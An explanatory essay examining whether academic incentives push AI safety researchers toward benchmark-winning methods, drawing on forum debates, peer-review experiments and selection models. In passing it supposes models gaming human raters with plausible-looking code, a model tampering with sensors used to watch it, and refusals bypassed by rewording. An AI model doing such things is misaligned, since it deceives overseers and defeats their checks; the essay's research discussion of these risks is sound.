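# Do academic AI safety researchers work on methods that win current benchmarks but would fail for advanced AI?

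## The worry and the argument behind it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Some of it takes place at universities, where researchers build careers mainly on peer-reviewed publications. A recurring worry is that these researchers get published for methods that score well on today's systems but may fail on far more capable ones. If so, many talented people are working on the wrong problems. The worry combines claims about how universities work with claims about how AI will change, and a person can accept some and reject others.

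### Models, benchmarks and the people who study them

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. A second stage, which takes less computing power, refines the result. For instance, developers may ask people to rate the model's answers, then adjust the weights so that it gives the kinds of answer people prefer more often.

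A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models or methods by a number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds in its glossary that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour. Benchmarks also record behaviour, and two models that give the same answers to every question in one may still act differently elsewhere. "Advanced AI" is a looser term for systems far more capable than those researchers tested a method on, including systems that exceed human experts.

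More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, and their affiliations give a fair picture of who does safety research. They came from universities such as Tsinghua and Berkeley, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, and state bodies such as the AI safety institutes of Korea and Japan. The news outlet Transformer reports in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that firms including OpenAI and DeepMind tightened limits on what their staff could publish from around 2022. Academics, by contrast, have to publish. Whether the worry is right matters more as the academic share of the field grows. A forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, predicted that it would grow because most people who might want to do the research, and most of the talent a funder could pay for,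 are already in universities.

### Two methods and one test

Suppose two research groups want to stop a model from giving wrong answers that look right. Group A asks people to rate the model's answers and trains the model to give answers like the ones they rate highly. Group B does the same, except that a second model first searches each answer for mistakes and shows the raters where to look. Both groups test on a benchmark of a thousand school mathematics problems. Suppose group A's model gets 94 percent right and group B's gets 91 percent, because the second model sometimes raises false alarms and misleads the raters. Reviewers see that A scored higher, and other groups adopt its method and try to beat it.

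Some years later, models write programs of fifty thousand lines, which no rater can read through. Under method A, raters now reward code that looks right, so the model learns to write code that looks right whether or not it is. Under method B, they can still check the line that the second model points to. B now works better, but nobody could have tested this when the papers came out, because models were not yet writing programs that long.

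A low score is not a good sign, since most methods that lose are worse. B could also fail if the second model overlooked the mistakes that matter. But a competent group and careful reviewers, using a fair benchmark, settled on the wrong method without anyone acting improperly.

### The exchange of March 2022

Simon Skade gave an early explicit statement of the worry in a comment posted on 28 March 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about advanced AI write. He was replying to the post *The role of academia in AI Safety* (PabloAMC, 2022). In it, PabloAMC argued that writing peer-reviewed papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and gives them the quick feedback that a young field needs. PabloAMC also argued that universities have the expertise and the mentors, and that the public looks to them to tell knowledge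 from quackery.

Skade replied that academia has poor incentives for the kind of progress that matters, because researchers are supposed to publish papers. They therefore "focus on what you can do with current ML [machine learning] systems" and "goodhart on some subproblems that don't take that long to solve". The verb comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. The complaint about incentives rested on Skade's expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, would be quite different from current systems, so work on aligning current systems would not be much use.

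PabloAMC thought this exaggerated, arguing that a field that did some goodharting would be better off than one unable to measure much progress at all. In reply to the forecast, PabloAMC said that deep learning, the technique behind current models, looked like the only viable path to AGI that anyone had found. Skade conceded that researchers who study present systems gain experience in working out principles, some of which will probably transfer. He still held that AGI would not run on transformers, the design behind the leading language models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most state-of-the-art general-purpose models are transformers. Nearly four years of large gains on the same basic design weaken the case for dismissing work on current systems because their successors will be built differently, though they do not refute a forecast about AGI.

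Neither cited data. Skade said he was not very confident in a related claim, that important parts of the safety problem fit badly into academic work.

Navaie (2026), of Lancaster University, has since made this complaint in an academic paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that the standard incentives of AI research, novelty and rapid publication, reward improvements in average performance and so undervalue rare failures with extreme consequences. The evidence so far is thin. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. But Navaie alone classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. The pilot also can't show whether publishing incentives are the cause.

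### Four premises

Spelled out as an argument, the worry needs four premises:

1. Academia pays for measurable gains on present systems (rewards).
2. Safety benchmarks miss what will matter later (measurement).
3. The methods that win on those benchmarks fail for advanced AI (transfer).
4. Much academic safety work consists of such methods, and it displaces better work (allocation).

If all four premises are true, universities spend much of their safety effort on methods that will not help with the most capable systems, and better work goes undone as a result. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent should give all four together only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). The premises are probably not independent. If benchmarks miss what matters later, the winning methods are more likely to fail, which raises the combined figure, though never above the chance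 given to the weakest premise.

Even if the rewards premise is false, academics might be working on the wrong methods because they believe in them or because they lack the means to do anything else. New prizes and hiring criteria would then change little, and redirecting the work would require persuading researchers or giving them the means to work on other methods.

If the measurement premise is false and benchmarks do pick out the methods that hold up later, the pressure to publish does good, because researchers who chase high scores make progress on the real problem. PabloAMC would then be right to want more of that pressure. Researchers do concede that their tests measure something that stands in for what matters. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of ten known kinds of failure, describes its evaluations as only proxies for misalignment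 in actual use. It adds that benchmarks need fresh curation for each model, because the tasks become easier as models become more capable.

If the transfer premise is false, the benchmarks are poor guides but the winning methods work anyway, by luck that no one could count on beforehand. Most papers leave open whether their methods transfer, and so does this study. It did not test whether its gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is a much milder change than the arrival of a far more capable system. A weaker form of the worry stands even while the transfer premise is unsettled. If the measurement premise holds, a high score is no evidence for or against a method working on advanced AI, so the field cannot tell which of its methods will last. Transfer also comes in degrees, as Skade in effect concedes. A method may stop working, for instance because raters can no longer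 check the answers, while what its inventors learned still applies.

The allocation premise is the easiest to overlook, because it depends on what academics would otherwise have done. A professor who publishes a paper on chatbot safety might otherwise have published on something unrelated to safety, in which case the paper displaced nothing of value to the field. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the 2022 thread, suspected that a university with money for a professorship in AGI safety would spend it on whatever its professors would have been doing anyway, and add the words "AGI safety" to the press releases. In that case the funder would lose money, but no better safety research would be lost. People also disagree about how much academic work helps safety by accident. One reader of the post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gave its author about a 30 percent chance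 of being roughly right, reasoning that alignment probably requires focused attention and that people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems.

### Three complaints that resemble it

The most familiar related complaint is that a method overfits a benchmark, meaning that it does well on the benchmark but badly on new questions today, with the same model. One cause is data contamination, when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports that some alignment methods, which train a model directly on human preferences between answers, save a great deal of computing power but may be prone to overfitting and have trouble with inputs unlike those in their training data. New questions are enough to expose overfitting, but Method A, in the case of the two groups, would pass any new set of school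 mathematics problems.

Safetywashing is the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. For example, a model might give fewer false answers because it knows more facts. This improvement is real and will probably carry over to more capable models, so the transfer premise does not apply. But calling it a safety gain is misleading, because developers would have got the same improvement anyway by making models more capable, and knowing more facts does not make a model more inclined to do what people want. Researchers have tried to measure how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability.

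Researchers who study present harms, such as biased decisions or systems that nobody can hold to account, never claimed to be solving a problem about advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. They sorted the papers by keyword, which captures a paper's vocabulary better than its purpose, so a "safety" paper in their count may not concern advanced AI. Even so, nearly half the papers belong to the ethics tradition, which has its own standard of success. An audit of a hiring tool, for example, succeeds if it leads to fairer hiring. Some in that tradition make the allocation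 complaint in reverse, saying that concern about speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from people already being harmed.

Suppose a method raises the rate at which today's chatbots refuse harmful requests on a benchmark from 95 to 99.9 percent. If users can get past it by rewording the request or writing in another language, the method has overfitted to the benchmark. If the researchers also switched to a more capable model, and that model refuses just as often without the method, then a paper that credits the method with the gain is safetywashing. If the researchers claim only that this year's chatbots will give less help to scammers, they are working on a present harm, and the worry about advanced AI does not apply to their work.

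Even if the method works on fresh requests, the gain comes from the method rather than the model, and its authors offer it as a step towards safe advanced AI, its value for that purpose depends largely on which danger they have in mind. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues treat refusal as a safeguard against misuse, for example by people who want help with a biological attack. That danger grows as models become more capable, so refusals stay relevant but have to meet a higher standard. Navaie considers a score of 99.9 percent less informative than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed, and arithmetic supports this view. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts on a model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). One success may be almost useless to the attacker if the model offers little more than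 a search engine does, but it may be enough if the model outperforms expert biologists. The method offers no direct protection, at any score, against a system that pursues aims nobody gave it, since such a system can do harm without receiving a harmful request.

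## How machine-learning conferences and careers reward research

A commenter in a 2022 online debate about public funding for AI safety distinguished a strong and a weak version of the first premise, that academia rewards measurable gains on present systems. In the strong version, people who try to do valuable research lose funding, tenure and standing to competitors who don't, and nearly all of them eventually leave academia. In the weak version, money and attention depend only loosely on the value of research, so some academics manage to do valuable work and many don't. The commenter thought the strong version was exaggerated but considered the weak one a serious problem.

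Funders should care which version is true. If the strong version is true, a grant for long-term safety work at a university would mostly be wasted, because the researchers who used it well would not last in academia. If the weak version is true, some of these researchers do last, and the funder has to find them.

It is hard to deny that academia rewards valuable research imperfectly, since no institution rewards value exactly. But this alone gives little support to the worry that academic safety researchers work on methods that win current benchmarks but would fail for advanced AI. That worry requires rewards to favor benchmark gains systematically, and some of the best-known evidence shows only that rewards are erratic.

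### From a student's project to a grant

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, where unpaid reviewers score each submission. Suppose a doctoral student wants to help people supervise models and has to choose between method A from the earlier example (training on raters' approval) and method B (the same training, plus a second model that points out possible mistakes).

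If she picks A, she starts with a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which the score to beat is 94 percent. A program can mark a thousand answers overnight, so she soon knows whether an idea has worked. To show B's value, she would need tasks that raters cannot check unaided, money to pay the raters, probably an ethics board's approval, and some way of knowing the right answers herself. She may not have time. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) and found that the median project took 123 days.

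If she picks A and reaches 96 percent, any reviewer can see the improvement over 94. With B, she would first have to persuade the reviewers that the problem is real and that her test of it is fair. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of how researchers use datasets, cite a complaint that authors need a record score on an established benchmark to publish, and that this holds back new ideas. They did not test the complaint.

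Conference papers also matter when a researcher looks for a job. Price (2014), a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The NIPS Experiment* that getting papers into top conferences is "hugely important for our careers". A hiring committee can count these papers without reading them, which favors candidates who have more of them.

Once hired, an academic needs grants. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation made about 20 percent fewer new grants in the financial year 2025, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. Allen and Taufer argue that where promotion depends on funding, academics may reasonably pursue what is fundable rather than what they think most important. They base this on their own experience and a study of science faculty, and call for surveys to check it. Fundable work need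 not produce benchmark gains, and Allen and Taufer worry more about large national programmes in AI and quantum computing, which pull universities towards a few topics. But preliminary results make a proposal easier to defend, and benchmark scores are a quick way to get them. Koch and colleagues trace benchmarking in machine learning to government funders who, after the slump in AI research of the 1980s, wanted to see what their grants were achieving.

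Even small advantages could add up to a large one. If, to take a made-up figure, choosing A raised her chance of success by a fifth at each of the four steps (finishing, publishing, getting hired, getting a grant), she would be about twice as likely to get through all of them (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Neither Price nor Allen and Taufer measured the advantage at any step, and it could be close to zero at some.

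### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014 the organisers picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired that conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, with 22 in common. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If they had accepted as many at random, each would have rejected about 74 percent. People still quote Price's earlier estimates of about 57 percent for the actual committees and 77.5 percent for random ones, but he assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5 percent of the papers, which would be 37 or 38 papers.

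The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that 50.6 percent of accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee, compared with about 77 percent if decisions were random. The committees agreed least about which papers to select for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

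ICLR has not run an experiment in which two committees review the same papers, but it publishes its reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to simulate second committees and estimated that they would disagree with the first on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. When Huang compared its main model with the real NeurIPS committees of 2021, the model showed less disagreement (21.9 percent against 26.6 percent), so the true rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher than estimated.

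Reviewers' scores are therefore inconsistent. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between scores and citations seven years later (ρ = 0.05). Among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere, those with higher scores did get more citations, so the reviewers could recognise weak work. Citations are a poor measure of value here, though, because if the whole field pursues benchmark results, papers that win on benchmarks will also be cited more.

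None of this shows that reviewers prefer benchmark gains. Two committees could always agree and both be wrong, for example if both chose papers by the number of references, as Cortes and Lawrence note. They also point out that disagreement can protect a kind of paper that a consistent committee would reject every time. On that view, noise in reviewing makes the strong version of the premise less likely. The student who works on method B will sometimes get reviewers who like it, and if not, she can resubmit the paper. One of Price's own papers was rejected three times before a leading theory conference accepted it and named it the best student paper.

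Noisy reviewing favors people who submit often. NeurIPS accepted 25.6 percent of submissions in 2021. Someone who finishes three four-month projects in a year, each with that chance, has a 59 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.744³). Someone who spends the year on one project would need more than double the usual chance to do as well, and reviewers agree so little about which papers are good that she is unlikely to get that advantage reliably. Short projects need something that researchers can measure quickly, and benchmarks provide it. Noisy reviewing can therefore indirectly push researchers toward methods that do well on benchmarks, even if no reviewer cares about benchmarks.

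### What researchers think of benchmarks, and how many they use

Many researchers in this system dislike it. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which gets computers to handle human language. They counted only answers from people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 88 percent agreed that the field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks, and 67 percent agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value.

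The survey also asked people to guess how many of their colleagues would agree. For the benchmark question, the average guess was 65 percent, 23 points too low. Michael and colleagues explain that such mistakes matter because a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important if she expects reviewers not to value it. If reviewers are less fond of benchmarks than authors suppose, some of the pressure comes from a misunderstanding, and publicising the result would relieve it a little. But people who say in a survey that benchmarks get too much attention may still, when they review a paper, ask why its table lacks a comparison with the best method.

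The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of the people who qualified. Americans were overrepresented (58 percent of respondents, against 35 percent of members of the field's main association), and 37 percent of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Those biases could change the 88 percent figure a good deal, though probably not enough to bring it below half. The survey was conducted in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. It also measured people's opinions of the reward system, which are weaker evidence than data on whom the system rewards.

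Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use, to measure how unevenly each research community spread its papers over the available datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median community's coefficient was 0.60, and their statistical model estimated a rise of 0.113 over the period. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Some communities mostly used datasets built for other tasks. For instance, only 7.49 percent of papers on generating images used datasets built for that purpose.

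Koch and colleagues partly accept an innocent explanation for this concentration, which is that researchers can compare methods only if they run them on the same test. The trend was also weakest in language research, the part of the field closest to most current safety work. Concentration there rose more slowly, if at all, since the direction of the trend depended on how Koch and colleagues set up their model. Language researchers also built more of their own datasets. The study ends in 2020, before chatbots became the main object of study. It shows that many researchers use the same few tests, as one would expect if record scores on those tests earned rewards, but it can't show that better work lost out as a result.

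### Four chips and somebody else's model

Academics would probably concentrate on existing systems even if nobody rewarded them for it, because they can't build new ones of the same size. Researchers train and run large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions, in which the typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The organisers recruited this small sample by word of mouth and social media. Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs among accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, though they counted university and company papers together and only about one paper in six stated a number. The mean was 46, because a few projects used very many.

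Newer figures cover the supply of computing power better than they cover how much a typical academic has. Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The NAIRR Pilot, an American programme to share computing resources for AI, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Over the decade to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the existing national systems, so a permanent programme may not help researchers at other universities much unless it changes who applies.

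A shortage of chips does not stop academics from publishing. They wrote about three-quarters of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection. At ICLR, the only conference in that study that released its rejected papers, rejected papers had used less computing power on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped almost entirely. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading NLP conferences, reaches the conclusion in its title. The shortage does affect which projects academics choose. Only 13.3 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified dealt with the first and most expensive stage of training. Most of the rest adapted existing models or studied how to run them.

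Most academics also lack full access to the most capable models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the National Science Foundation, explains that researchers can pay to question a model such as GPT-4 but cannot get the model itself. This rules out any experiment that changes the weights or examines the model's internal workings. Some academics get access to a company's computers through a joint project or an internship, but they can't always publish the work. Most use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In Hao and colleagues' count, the most used was Llama, a family of models from Meta.

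The student with method A can retrain Llama on four GPUs and report a better score. To test whether the method works on the best model in the world, she has to ask that model's owner for access. So some of what looks like chasing benchmarks is researchers doing what their equipment allows. The same limits mean that academic papers often report gains on models that were behind the best ones at the time of testing.

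### Eight months from the test to the talk

By the time a paper appears, the model it tested is further behind the newest ones. In 2021, NeurIPS submissions were due by 28 May and decisions came on 28 September, 123 days later, which is also the median length of a whole project in Hao and colleagues' survey. The conference meets in December, so a student who tested a method in April presents it eight months later. Allen and Taufer report that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, it triples in those eight months (2^(8/5) ≈ 3). Computing power isn't the same as capability, but a threefold increase is enough to make results on the older model look dated.

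Researchers avoid some of this delay by posting papers online before review, where other specialists can read them, but the career reward still comes only after a conference accepts the paper. A student who applies for jobs in the autumn may have a finished paper that no conference has accepted, and if reviewers reject it, she needs about four more months for the next round. This risk is another reason to choose short projects.

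The delay could also have the opposite effect. A record score on one model matters less by December, when a newer model may beat it without any special method. A result that holds on five models of different sizes stays useful for longer, so an author who expects the delay has some reason to look for one. Readers in December can also run the April method on a model that did not exist in April, a small test of whether the method transfers. The review experiments did not test whether reviewers give credit for evidence that a method transfers.

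### Fast progress and secure jobs

Koch and colleagues criticize shared benchmarks but also credit them with helping to turn machine learning into a "rapid discovery science". Well-funded institutions pay for a dataset once, and anyone can then compete on it. A single agreed measure shows which of two methods did better, so researchers have less need for slow peer review to judge whether the field is making progress.

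The review experiments strengthen this defence. If half the variation in scores is private opinion, a benchmark result is one of the few things in a paper on which two reviewers have to agree. A conference that told its reviewers to ignore such results would have to rely more on opinion, and its decisions might reflect the value of papers even less closely. But the defence assumes that a higher benchmark score reflects real improvement. Image recognition improved quickly because a program that labels more photographs correctly is, for most purposes, better at recognising images. The measurement premise concerns whether a higher score on a safety benchmark likewise means a safer model.

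A second reply is that tenure protects unfashionable work. It does protect the professor, since a university can't easily dismiss one for studying method B. This is a serious objection to the strong version of the premise, under which almost no professors would do such work. The field isn't uniformly hostile to them either. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 58 percent agreed that understanding the development and risks of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 36 percent thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war.

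However, tenure protects researchers less than it seems to. Professors get it only after years of having to publish and win grants like everyone else, and people who have succeeded at one kind of work often keep doing it. Tenure also secures a salary, but not the money for GPUs or raters. Most important, many of the experiments are done by students and junior researchers, who don't have tenure. A considerate professor may hesitate to risk a student's career on a question that may take four years to answer. Tenure works best for research that a professor can do alone with little equipment, such as theory.

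### Whether safety papers are different

The evidence so far concerns machine learning or computing in general. Neither the NeurIPS experiments nor the studies by Michael, Koch and Hao reported separate results for safety papers, and there are reasons to expect those papers to differ. Safety researchers can also get money from private funders who want something other than a record score. Safety is younger than image recognition and has fewer established benchmarks, so a researcher can build a reputation by creating a benchmark rather than by getting the top score on one. NeurIPS has a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks, which Koch and colleagues welcomed as a way to reward such work. But many safety papers go to the same conferences and reviewers as other machine-learning papers, and their authors apply for the same jobs.

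ICLR's reviews are public, including those of rejected papers, so a researcher could check whether safety submissions with the best result on an established benchmark got higher scores. A positive answer would be hard to interpret, because a group that gets the best result may also write better papers. A conference could get around this with the double-review design, sending one committee a copy of a safety paper with the table of benchmark results and another committee a copy with only the argument and the other experiments. Some authors would object to having half their reviewers see a weaker paper, so the conference would have to take any paper that either committee chose to accept, as NeurIPS did in 2014. The difference in acceptance rates between the two sets of copies would show how much a benchmark result improves a safety paper's chance of acceptance.

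## Easy problems and useful simplified problems

Even a paper that reports no benchmark scores needs a result, and some problems yield results much more easily than others. The pressure to publish can therefore affect which problem a researcher picks, before she has thought about benchmarks. Choosing a problem because it is easy to make progress on, whether or not it matters, is called the streetlight effect. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

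John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) argues that most researchers across the alignment field work on easy problems. The people in his examples live on short grants, attend training programmes such as MATS, or run AI companies, and he doesn't blame peer review. If he is right, the problem isn't specific to universities, and a funder who moved money from professors to nonprofits would get the same kind of research.

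### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's argument begins with two hypothetical newcomers who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves. Bob works on debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges who is right. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. They can see that he is making progress on something, but it is much harder to measure whether that work will help humanity survive.

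According to Wentworth, companies also favor convenient views about safety. He imagines a chief executive who wants to build AGI first and needs a safety strategy. One adviser believes that alignment is incompatible with racing. Another adviser's views allow for a little racing, so the company adopts a version of those.

Selection explains who stays in the field, but Wentworth thinks that newcomers also drift towards easy problems on their own. His third character, Carol, studies ELK and notices that a model might tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. People would then see no sign of a problem, so researchers could not improve their methods by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may tell herself that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will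 help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't look for a justification, because her friends treat her work as useful.

Wentworth bases this on his impressions of people he has met. He blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do good. He thinks their typical members don't know enough mathematics and science to tackle the hard problems, and that the field should look for people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. A reviewer of the post objected that he was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, and a commenter speaking for the programme said that only about a fifth of its recent intake were undergraduates.

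### A hundred researchers over five years

A model with made-up numbers illustrates how strong selection could be. Fifty researchers choose an easy problem, on which each has a 60 percent chance of getting a result in any year. Fifty others choose a hard problem, where the chance is 10 percent. Nobody switches problems, but half of those who get no result in a year leave the field. The easy problem therefore loses 20 percent of its researchers each year, and the hard one loses 45 percent. After five years, about 16 people still work on the easy problem (50 × 0.8⁵) and two or three on the hard one (50 × 0.55⁵). The easy problem's share of researchers has risen from 50 to 87 percent.

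This calculation doesn't use the value of either problem, so the answer would be 87 percent whether the easy problem were the key to AI safety or a waste of time. Selection can therefore explain why researchers in a field concentrate on easy problems, but it isn't evidence that those problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth himself says that, under his selection model, the easy things could turn out to be the right ones to work on.

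Some of the assumptions matter much more than others:

| Assumption changed | Share on the easy problem after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| The hard problem yields a result 30% of the time, not 10% | 74% |
| A tenth of those without a result leave, not half | 57% |
| The same proportion leaves each group | 50% |

Most of the effect comes from how harshly the field penalizes a year without results. A funder could eliminate the effect by expecting work on the hard problem to produce no results in nine years out of ten and renewing grants accordingly, or by renewing grants at random.

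So this kind of selection is probably weaker among tenured professors than among people on six-month grants, but it may be just as strong among doctoral students.

The model also leaves out newcomers. If one replaces each person who leaves, the result depends heavily on whether newcomers copy the people who stayed. If they split evenly between the problems, the easy share settles at about 69 percent. If they choose in proportion to the number of people already working on each problem, as students do when they take up a supervisor's subject, the easy share reaches 87 percent after five years and 98 percent after ten.

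### When laboratories inherit habits

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a fuller model around this kind of copying. They simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A laboratory can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Its power, *W*, is its chance of recognising a true hypothesis, and its effort, *e*, is the care it takes. It mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one with probability

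*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*),

so care reduces errors, but it also slows the laboratory down. Every so often an old laboratory closes, and one with many publications founds a new laboratory that inherits its habits with small random changes.

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives an error rate of 5 percent. When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort change, effort fell steadily. At the minimum effort of 1, the formula gives an error rate of 67 percent. A laboratory at that minimum publishes almost nine times as many new findings as a careful one, and 88 percent of its findings are false, compared with 36 percent at the start. Effort falls because careful laboratories leave fewer descendants, not because any laboratory cheats or decides to lower its standards.

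Laboratories' effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost a hundred times the payoff it had received for the original paper. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the part where laboratories can change how often they replicate. In the corrected version, laboratories for a time do almost nothing except careless replications, which are easy to publish, and then return to careless new work. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error, which does not change their conclusions, in a correction to the original paper.

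A follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), says the process needs only two conditions to start. Hiring and promotion must have bottlenecks, and getting through them must depend on numbers that people can exploit. Academic safety research probably meets both. Repeating a study can in principle expose the false findings that careless laboratories publish. But Bob's results may all be true, and if debate is the wrong problem, his experiments will replicate and still be of no use, so the usual remedies for bad science won't help.

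Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved in five decades, although statisticians complained throughout. Wentworth has no comparable record of which problems alignment researchers chose and what came of them.

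Even in theory, selection does not always lead to careless science. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the model so that effort also improves a laboratory's choice of hypotheses, raising the share that are true from 1 percent to as much as 25 percent. Careful science then became stable, because laboratories that cut back slightly on effort chose worse hypotheses but still tested them fairly strictly, and so had fewer positive results to publish. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses without effort, standards collapsed as before. Even when better hypotheses did require effort, a field could end up with careless science, depending on where it started.

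This rescue assumes that thinking harder about what to study leads to more publications. But in Wentworth's story, Alice thinks hard about ELK for months and ends up with nothing to publish. A field could change that by counting a clear explanation of why a problem is hard to solve as a result. Alice could then have published what she learned, and the next person to try ELK could have started from it.

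### Replies to Wentworth

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thinks that much of what he calls streetlighting is researchers correctly choosing tractable problems, where a year of work achieves the most. In the model of a hundred researchers, a year of work yields an average of 0.6 results on the easy problem and 0.1 on the hard one, so the hard problem is the better choice only if one result on it is worth more than six on the easy one. Wentworth could accept the arithmetic and answer that Bob's results on the easy problem are worth nothing, however many he gets. The calculation also assumes that every researcher is equally useful, but the fiftieth person on a popular problem probably adds less than the first. Even someone who values Bob's work may therefore want the next newcomer to join Alice.

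Leo Gao, who also works on alignment, replied that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. He pointed out that AI has advanced at alarming speed even though, in his view, at least 90 percent of NeurIPS papers contribute nothing towards AGI. Wentworth answered that he worries less about the amount of bad work than about its success in attracting attention and recruits. Gao said the same was true of research on making AI more capable, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and few people noticed some of the papers that later proved most important.

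This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from bad incentives that a field is making no progress. But capabilities researchers could correct their mistakes by seeing what worked. Once large language models could write passable essays, anyone could see that the unfashionable approach worked, and money and people followed. Researchers can't give a similar demonstration in advance for a method meant to control systems more capable than any yet built. Alignment may well have a few people doing excellent work, but they are harder to identify.

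The most serious objection is that Wentworth assumes what he needs to show. He says that he takes the prevalence of streetlighting as given, and he refers doubters to his own essays and Nate Soares's. Soares's case rests on a forecast he calls the sharp left turn, in which a system's abilities at some point begin to generalise very widely, its alignment does not keep up, and the properties that made it safe break down. Someone who expects this has good reason to think that most current work doesn't address the main problem, but there is much less reason to think so if abilities will grow gradually, with time to adjust methods.

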